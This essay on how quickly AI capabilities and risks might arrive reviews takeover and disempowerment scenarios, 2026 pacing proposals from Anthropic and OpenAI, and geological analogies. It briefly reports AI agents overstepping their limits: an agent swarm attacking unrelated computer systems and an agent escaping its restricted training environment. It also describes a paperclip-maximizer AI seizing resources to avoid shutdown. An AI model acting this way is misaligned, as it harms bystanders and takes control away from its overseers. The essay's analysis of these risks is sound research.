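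In *AI biosecurity* (2026), a discussion with Ramez Naam, the economics writer Noah Smith calls AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill as a side effect of spreading, whereas a person with AI could design one to kill. Even if AI improved at biology by the same small amount every month, the first outbreak of a designed virus would still come suddenly, once AI was good enough to help someone make one.

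AI's abilities can also grow much faster than their effects. AI abruptly began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026, but Smith wrote in another article that year in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that most people still commuted, sat at computers and got paid much as before. Employment had not changed much, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable.

Experts who disagree about the risk of catastrophe disagree about both the gradual and sudden paths to it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about what AI could currently do and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast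 new abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample, but the wider disagreement plausibly depends on these two questions.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt, large-scale event causes this outcome. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse.

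The best-known decisive scenario is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that is far more capable than people and whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without malice, it has reason to act against people, because they might switch it off and it could use the resources they live on. It acquires computers, then control of factories and power supplies, and each gain makes it better at acquiring more. Kasirzadeh points out that nothing would hold back this AI in the way that a shortage of prey eventually limits the number of predators.

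Her accumulative scenario is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals have broken into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Society still functions until the following happens:

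1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable.
3. Riots break out, and people who no longer trust the news or one another cannot agree on how to restore order.
4. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious under the abnormal conditions.
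5. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh says that even a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in this example, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The accumulated harms matter only to the extent that a society without them would have recovered, which the scenario does not establish.

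Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

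Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more useful than the simple paperclip story. She recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. But these bodies would need to know when accumulated damage was approaching a critical level, and she leaves setting those levels to later work.

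### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that would not need a trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to run. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also by being needed. Nobody has seen what happens when that need disappears.

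Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. If AI did their jobs more cheaply, workers would lose most of that income, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

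Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI even if their managers disliked it. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide faster. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a person takes years to train. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules for people, and few such rules apply to AI. Workers who expect AI to take over a skill have little reason to learn it, which makes companies depend on AI even more.

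States could change in a similar way. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but it would have little incentive to represent them if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. AI could also give it much more influence over what citizens believe and do. In culture, AI could produce much of the art and even provide companionship, so people would have less say in which ideas spread.

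Gradual harm from AI need not look like a disaster while it is happening. Suppose people's total income starts at 60 percent of the economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, people earn about 2.4 times as much as at the start, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 8 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is producing more than ever.

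One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with others. A person using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but AI may be able to make that decision and do the arithmetic too.

Another objection is that people might notice what was happening and stop it. The reply is that economic, political and cultural systems influence one another, which would make resistance difficult. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, and then replace more workers. This does not show how likely resistance is to fail.

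Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify clearly, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. On this view, the need for human work is a useful bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

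If Narayanan is right, the economy would always need some people. But it could need only a small number of supervisors, which would leave most people with little economic power. He also accepts that AI that improved itself with no human involvement could upset the balance.

### Thresholds and slow adoption

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that gradual progress in AI could give way to a sudden jump. Their argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* starts from the chain reaction in uranium and the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Nobody knows which change took human ancestors past their threshold, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar one.

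A model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new design and a decade of research. AI might also lack just one of the abilities it needs, such as long-term memory, which would make the others far more useful.

AI has improved greatly as models have grown, but size alone has not so far made it surpass people as people surpassed chimpanzees. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, which is roughly five fourfold increases. This hardly counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they do not say where the threshold for such a leap is. For the same reason, a record of smooth progress could never refute them. Their argument is a good reason not to find smooth progress reassuring, but it gives little help in predicting when a leap will come.

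They also expect AI to kill everyone if it becomes better than people at predicting and steering the world, whether it gets there quickly or slowly. They care about thresholds because these shorten the time to respond. Bacteria that double every hour cover less than 1 percent of a dish seven hours before they fill it. But a threshold in ability does not show that an AI beyond it would be hostile or impossible to control, so the prediction of disaster needs separate support.

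Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect people to have much more time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them and deciding to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. Since they think benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, they expect its effects to arrive slowly however fast the methods improve.

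*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence and then disputes it. The two had studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on statistical methods decades old. A program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

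AI Futures replies that hospitals and courts are unusually cautious, and that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. One study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Another found that use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The adopters that matter most in the group's forecast are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and a laboratory can start using its own new model at once. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will have no discontinuities, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerous, comparing it to skiing down Mount Everest.

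A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion has not handed over the decision, so these figures make the change look larger than it is. But slow adoption matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. Gradual disempowerment requires most of the economy to adopt AI, so cautious hospitals and courts would delay it. A cyberattack or an engineered virus requires only one group with access to a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defenses outside the model, such as email filters, which catch fraudulent messages whatever software wrote them. This is sensible, but defenders would have to adopt new tools as fast as attackers do.

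### Judging takeoff by its effects

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect human-level AI soon, but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If AI became able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, for example, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they then made in each calendar year.

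On the fast view, AI spends some months improving its own software, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't speed itself up greatly until it has also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many skeptics expect a modest speedup at most, which Cotra calls no takeoff at all.

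Speed matters for conflict between countries because faster progress makes the same head start a larger lead in weapons. If technology advances by 100 years in each calendar year, a country with a six-month head start is 50 years ahead in weapons, compared with one year ahead if technology advances by two years.

Cotra's measure is easier to check than most claims about superintelligence, but it would give poor warning of a fast takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff think physical technology will hardly change while the software is improving, so ordinary progress in batteries could mean either that there is no takeoff or that one is about to affect the physical world. The measure would also miss harms that need no new physical technology, such as propaganda and job losses.

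In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has come to doubt that debates about AI safety should center on an intelligence explosion. He summarizes Naam's argument that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that further gains will require more and more resources. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as abruptly as it did at mathematics, because in both fields it can practice on problems whose answers it can check. Smith's own worry about viruses is one reason to share his doubt, since an AI could help make one without ever learning to improve itself. An explosion would still affect how much time people had to prepare.

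Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with the skeptics but finds that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Slower progress would make a sudden takeover less likely, but it would do less to prevent accumulative harm, which requires only that AI keep improving and spreading.

### Long stress and a sudden blow

Paleontologists have used the fossil record to test the effect of a similar combination of slow and sudden harm. In *Press/Pulse*, Arens and West (2006) took from ecology the terms "press" for a disturbance that stresses living things over many generations and "pulse" for one that suddenly kills large numbers of them. Vast lava eruptions, like those of the Deccan Traps, represented presses, and impacts from space represented pulses. The average extinction rate was higher in geological ages that had both.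 In ages with only one, it was statistically no different from the rate in ages with neither.

Arens and West's fuller study, *Press-pulse* (2008), compared 73 intervals from about the last 250 million years. Unusually high extinction was most frequent in intervals with both eruptions and an impact, and neither alone raised its frequency by a statistically significant amount. Larger craters were associated with more extinction in intervals that also had eruptions. Arens and West admitted that the combination could not explain every interval of high extinction.

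In Kasirzadeh's scenario, unemployment, surveillance and distrust correspond to the press, and the cyberattack to the pulse. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases and stockpiles of nuclear weapons, but the extinction account fits her scenario better in one respect, because it gives the final shock a separate role. By analogy, the size of a shock may be a poor predictor of the damage unless one also knows how strained society already was. People might then reduce the danger by relieving the strain, even if they could not predict the shock.

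The geological evidence is less secure than this suggests. The 73 intervals average about 3.5 million years each, so eruptions and an impact could fall in the same interval and still be more than a million years apart. At the end of the Cretaceous, the main volcanic warming seems to have ended well before the impact.

Henehan and Witts (2023), in *Continental flood basalts do not drive later Phanerozoic extinctions*, argue that the oceans became better at absorbing volcanic carbon dioxide after shelled plankton spread through them in the age of the dinosaurs, so later eruptions would have done less harm. Green, Renne and Brenhin Keller (2023), in *Reply to Henehan and Witts*, recalculated the match between eruptions and extinctions for roughly the last 190 million years and maintain that the link holds. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, a 2023 review, finds that mass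 extinctions had several unrelated triggers.

There is no record of collapses caused by AI to compare, and no agreed measure of how much strain a society is under. Researchers could start by checking whether countries with less trust and more unemployment recovered more slowly from similar blackouts or epidemics. That would test whether strain makes shocks worse, but not whether AI would cause enough strain or shocks to end a civilization.

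The combination could be more likely with AI because the same systems could both weaken a society and help someone attack it, whereas volcanic eruptions do not make asteroid impacts more likely. Suppose a society is under severe strain in 20 percent of decades and suffers a major shock in 10 percent. If the two are independent, they coincide in 2 percent of decades, but if AI raises the chance of a shock in strained decades to 30 percent, they coincide in 6 percent.

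## Where the comparison fails because people design AI

Volcanoes and asteroids have no aims, and Lyell saw that creatures with aims might be a problem for his theory. Human beings were a new kind of cause, and they had appeared after the Earth had existed for ages without them. In the first volume of *Principles of Geology*, he asked whether this ought to destroy all confidence in the uniformity of nature. If one unprecedented cause could arise, others might have arisen earlier, and "what security have we that they may not arise hereafter?" He admitted that the objection would be unanswerable if he were defending absolute uniformity, in which the same events recur throughout time.

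Lyell replied that he was defending a weaker claim. According to Moynihan, Lyell imagined that a distant observer could not miss what people had done to the Earth's surface, but still decided that the novelty was of "a moral nature" and not a physical one. People have reasons for what they do, but they dig, burn and build under the same physical laws as before. Moynihan calls this division between the moral and the physical specious, because minds are part of nature too.

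Lyell's answer did little to defend the uniformity of rate, as one of his own examples shows. When Europeans settled in Australia, he wrote, they brought skills that had taken centuries to develop, imported foreign plants and large animals, and began to wipe out native species. This was "a mightier revolution" in a short time than the first human inhabitants had caused in many centuries. Lyell meant that if such upheavals were compatible with a uniform system, so was the first arrival of human beings. But although no law of nature had changed, the landscape had begun to change much faster because people had arrived with new tools.

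The question stayed in the book for decades. In the 1850 edition, the last topic listed for the chapter *Theory of the Progressive Development of Organic Life at Successive Geological Periods* is still how far the introduction of man had changed the system.

Whewell thought human history counted against uniformity. He grouped geology with other studies that explain the present by tracing past causes, including the histories of languages and states. He allowed that the causes at work in early societies might resemble those of his own day, but asked "who has speculated successfully, assuming an identity of such causes?" Nobody could point to a language then developing its first grammatical endings, or to a nation inventing writing without foreign influence.

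He was a little too confident about languages, because deaf children at new schools in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar from the late 1970s, while linguists watched. His example of writing is better. Once one society can write, its neighbours can copy the idea, so the conditions in which people first invented writing become rare. An invention such as writing or AI can change the conditions for every later invention, whereas an asteroid impact has no effect on when the next one will come.

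### Designers look for large gains

AI researchers try many ideas, discard most and keep the ones that help, whereas a river cuts a canyon without any search for a faster way. Hutton believed that the Earth had a designer too, but one who had set it running and left it alone, while AI developers constantly revise their systems.

Whether this search produces jumps depends on how common very large gains are. Suppose the gains from ideas average 1 percent and follow an exponential distribution, so larger gains quickly become rare. The best of 10 ideas will improve the model by about 2.9 percent on average, and the best of 1,000 by about 7.5 percent, which is only about 2.6 times as much for a hundred times as much searching. If instead gains of twice any given size are always a quarter as common, a hundred times as much searching typically finds a best idea about ten times as large, and a few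 ideas may account for much of the total progress.

Unlike evolution, designers can also abandon a working design and start again, which makes a sudden jump easier. But they look for small improvements and use them as soon as they find them, which is why Christiano expected AI to improve more smoothly than our ancestors' brains did. Without knowing the distribution of gains, we cannot tell which effect is larger, so the search by itself favours neither gradual nor sudden change.

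### Money and feedback

Unlike erosion, AI development depends on funding. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how AI went from a niche academic field to the core strategy of many of the world's largest companies, which were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it.

Spending on this scale makes upward jumps harder because it is already growing so fast. Suppose developers triple their computing power every year, and each tripling brings the same gain in ability. A company that suddenly used ten times as much computing power would get about two years' worth of progress at once. To get ten years' worth, AI Impacts' minimum for a moderate discontinuity, it would need about 59,000 times as much. Growth in spending therefore makes gradual improvement more likely, though progress could slow suddenly if investors lost confidence.

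The pace of AI progress depends on more than money. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at major AI companies.

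Geology has feedback as well. Ice reflects sunlight, which cools the ground and allows more ice to form. But an AI system may also improve the feedback process itself, by finding a better way to train its successor, which ice cannot do. This makes fast change more likely, though not necessarily a discontinuity, and would leave people less time to react.

### Forecasts that change what happens

AI forecasts can affect how AI develops, because developers, investors and governments read them, whereas Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age had no effect on the Earth. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a report that predicted dire outcomes from AI development. The group then tried to prevent those outcomes. In July 2026 it proposed slowing research so that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would not arrive until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

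Other people used METR's November assessment of Anthropic in a similar way. Eight days after METR published it, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) called it substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. Jurkovic concluded that people without technical skills should press AI companies or California's government for a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a smooth takeoff, also called for a pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Christiano now thought AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months.

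A forecaster who may influence events has to state how they assume people will respond. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a fast takeoff if nobody intervenes. If there is an even chance that governments will intervene, and intervention would cut the risk to 10 percent, the overall chance is 35 percent. The forecaster could correctly report either figure, depending on whether the forecast allows for intervention. If no fast takeoff happens, it will be hard to tell whether the forecaster was wrong or people took the warning seriously.

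People can also respond to forecasts by hurrying. If a company expects the first laboratory with automated researchers to leave its rivals behind, the company has a reason to try to be first. Forecasts could therefore make change more gradual or more sudden.

It is hard to say how much forecasts have affected developers so far, but actual events seem to have mattered at least as much. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because of the acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped its restricted training environment.

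### The pacing decisions of 2026

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. This is a good objection to applying return periods to AI, because the formula that quantified Whewell's argument assumes a constant average rate.

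But no single company controls the total risk. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 9.6 percent. If one developer eliminates its risk, the total falls to only 7.8 percent, but if all five halve theirs, it falls to 4.9 percent. Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself.

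Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, according to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

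A delay that matters commercially may have little effect on the overall pace of AI development. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks but continued its research, so it could keep improving the methods it would use when the run began. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay had postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though he thought this figure was slightly low.

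Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He called the idea "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison has some merit, since a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. If a model's usefulness to researchers doubles every 131 days, as the time horizon has recently done, a model 60 days behind is about 73 percent as useful as the newest one. If usefulness doubles every 30 days, a model 60 days behind is 25 percent as useful.

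In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait for every new model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait is repeated with each model, but it stays fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimated that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

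Lifland wants much more, including a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree partly about how long it will take researchers to learn to make very capable AI safe, and the history of geology has no bearing on that question.

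OpenAI proposed a different approach on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

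OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the discussion but doubted that perplexity could work as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he notes that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. A limit on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into that stage.

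Some evidence suggests how much they might gain by doing so. Ivanov compared models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose pretraining had reached the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores did overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, which is far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so work that now takes a year would take up to about 23 months.

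Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text with a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what they call an overhang. If a limit stops companies from training better models but lets them keep discovering better methods, unused improvements pile up. If these would double AI's ability every four months and the limit lasted a year, a company could apply an eightfold improvement in perhaps a month once the limit ended. That jump would be far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but it would compress a year of progress into a month. The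 same could happen if someone stole the methods.

Glacial Lake Missoula filled behind its ice dam in much the same way, but people can control how quickly an overhang builds and how they release it. Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods as well as the training itself. They still favour OpenAI's proposal without the restriction on research, because the time gained at the start may be worth more than the time lost later, and because governments or companies might keep the limit or relax it slowly. Pacing can therefore make progress more gradual, but a badly designed limit could end in a sudden rise.

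### Records that developers control

Lyell's comparison between missing rock layers and buried cities worked because the eruptions had nothing to do with changes in language. AI companies, by contrast, choose when to release a model and which results to publish, often based on the results themselves. They may advertise a success to attract customers or hide one to keep rivals from copying it.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on this conflict. Publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan published the equivalent data for Anthropic soon afterwards and remarked that laboratories rarely share it. Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from METR's report.

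Companies can choose the gaps in the record of AI progress. This doesn't make gradual or sudden change in AI itself more likely, but it can make progress look more sudden or slower than it is. Tests that correct for random gaps, such as those paleontologists use for the Signor–Lipps effect, may therefore give the wrong answer for AI.

AI researchers do have one advantage over geologists. Erosion destroys rock permanently, but an AI company usually still has the data it has not published. An evaluator who works inside the company can ask to see it, and a government could require the company to hand it over.

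### Explaining the past and predicting the future

Stephen Jay Gould titled a short 1970 article *History Versus Prophecy*, and the same distinction separates geology from AI forecasting. Geologists mostly practise retrodiction, working out what happened from the traces it left, whereas AI forecasters have to predict an event that has left no traces because it has not happened.

A past event often leaves more evidence than anyone needs to identify it. The impact at the end of the Cretaceous left iridium, fractured quartz, drops of glass and a crater. Suppose a geologist starts by giving such an impact a 1 in 1,000 chance, then makes three independent discoveries, each 20 times as likely if it happened as if it did not. Together they multiply the odds by 8,000, raising the probability to about 89 percent. If a forecaster starts with even odds on an intelligence explosion and finds one piece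 of evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not, the probability rises only to 67 percent.

Retrodiction also requires less knowledge of how the process works than prediction does. Bretz could establish that a flood had crossed the scablands without knowing where the water came from. To predict that flood, someone would have needed to know about the lake, the ice dam and the depth of water at which the dam would float.

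Geologists can study many extinctions and floods, but AI forecasters have only one case, and it is unfinished. Although AI forecasters can compare individual abilities and training runs, nobody has seen a complete takeoff. Earthquake forecasters face a similar difficulty because they cannot say when a fault will slip, but they can estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur across many faults. A single takeoff provides no such frequency, which is a reason for less confidence in forecasts of both gradual and sudden takeoff.

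### Why designed technology often improves steadily

None of this means that a technology has to develop erratically because people design it. Moore's law held for roughly half a century, with a doubling about every two years. Many products also follow an experience curve, in which

cost = c · x^(−b)

where x is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made, c is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly they learn. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11 percent of its starting level. Solar panels have followed a similar curve.

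These trends can be steadier than the work behind them because the successes and failures of many people partly cancel out. Suppose a technology improves through n contributions a year, all with the same average size, and each contribution's standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) is as large as its average. The variation in the total, as a share of its average, is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρ)

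where ρ is the correlation between contributions. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all rise and fall together.

| Contributions a year | Variation if they are independent | Variation if their correlation is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 percent | 66 percent |
| 25 | 20 percent | 53 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 51 percent |

Independent contributions soon average out. With a correlation of 0.25, the variation never falls below 50 percent, however many contributors there are.

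Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, but each runs many projects at once, so there are far more contributions than companies. The small number of companies might still make the record of progress uneven, but correlation between them is probably the greater concern. They read the same research, hire from one another and use similar designs, so a single breakthrough can soon speed up all of them.

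Using AI for research could raise the correlation further. Human researchers have different ideas and make different mistakes. But if copies of one model suggest most of a company's experiments, an improvement in that model may help every project at once, and a shared blind spot may hold all of them back. A smooth trend from when people did the research is therefore weaker evidence about progress once AI does it.

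The averaging also fails if one contribution can be as large as all the others combined, which can happen with earthquakes but not with most river floods. The distribution of gains from searching raises the same issue.

Some of the regularity in chip progress came from planning. Chip companies and their suppliers treated Moore's law as a timetable, because a supplier of machines or materials needed to know when the next generation of chips would be ready. Both spent more on research as each doubling became harder. The trend continued partly because people expected it to, unlike radioactive decay, which happens whatever people expect. Developers who agreed on a slower timetable for AI could perhaps make AI progress regular too, but each would have to trust the others to keep to it.

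### Which inferences survive

Bartha's test requires an analogy to state the link it relies on, and no known difference between the two cases may break that link. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from how often the Earth has had catastrophes fails this test. The rate of large impacts depends on how many asteroids and comets cross the Earth's orbit, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on safeguards that a company could strengthen or drop next month. The argument that AI will change slowly because mountains do also fails, because the pace of AI depends partly on people's decisions and no one sets the rate of erosion.

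Whewell's argument about short records still applies to AI, but in a weaker form. A few years without a rare event are poor evidence that it cannot happen, whether its cause is a fault in the Earth's crust or a decision in a laboratory. Geologists can sometimes estimate the average time between such events, but AI forecasters have no stable rate to estimate.

The argument that steady causes can have sudden effects applies almost unchanged to AI. It requires something that builds up and a threshold that holds back its effects, and a system that people design can have both. In an overhang, for example, people would create the threshold themselves. To apply the argument to a particular case, a forecaster still has to show that the threshold exists and estimate how close it is.

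Sedgwick's objection to Lyell applies more strongly to AI than to the Earth. He could only suggest that nature might once have combined matter in ways no one had seen, while AI companies pay thousands of people to look for new combinations.
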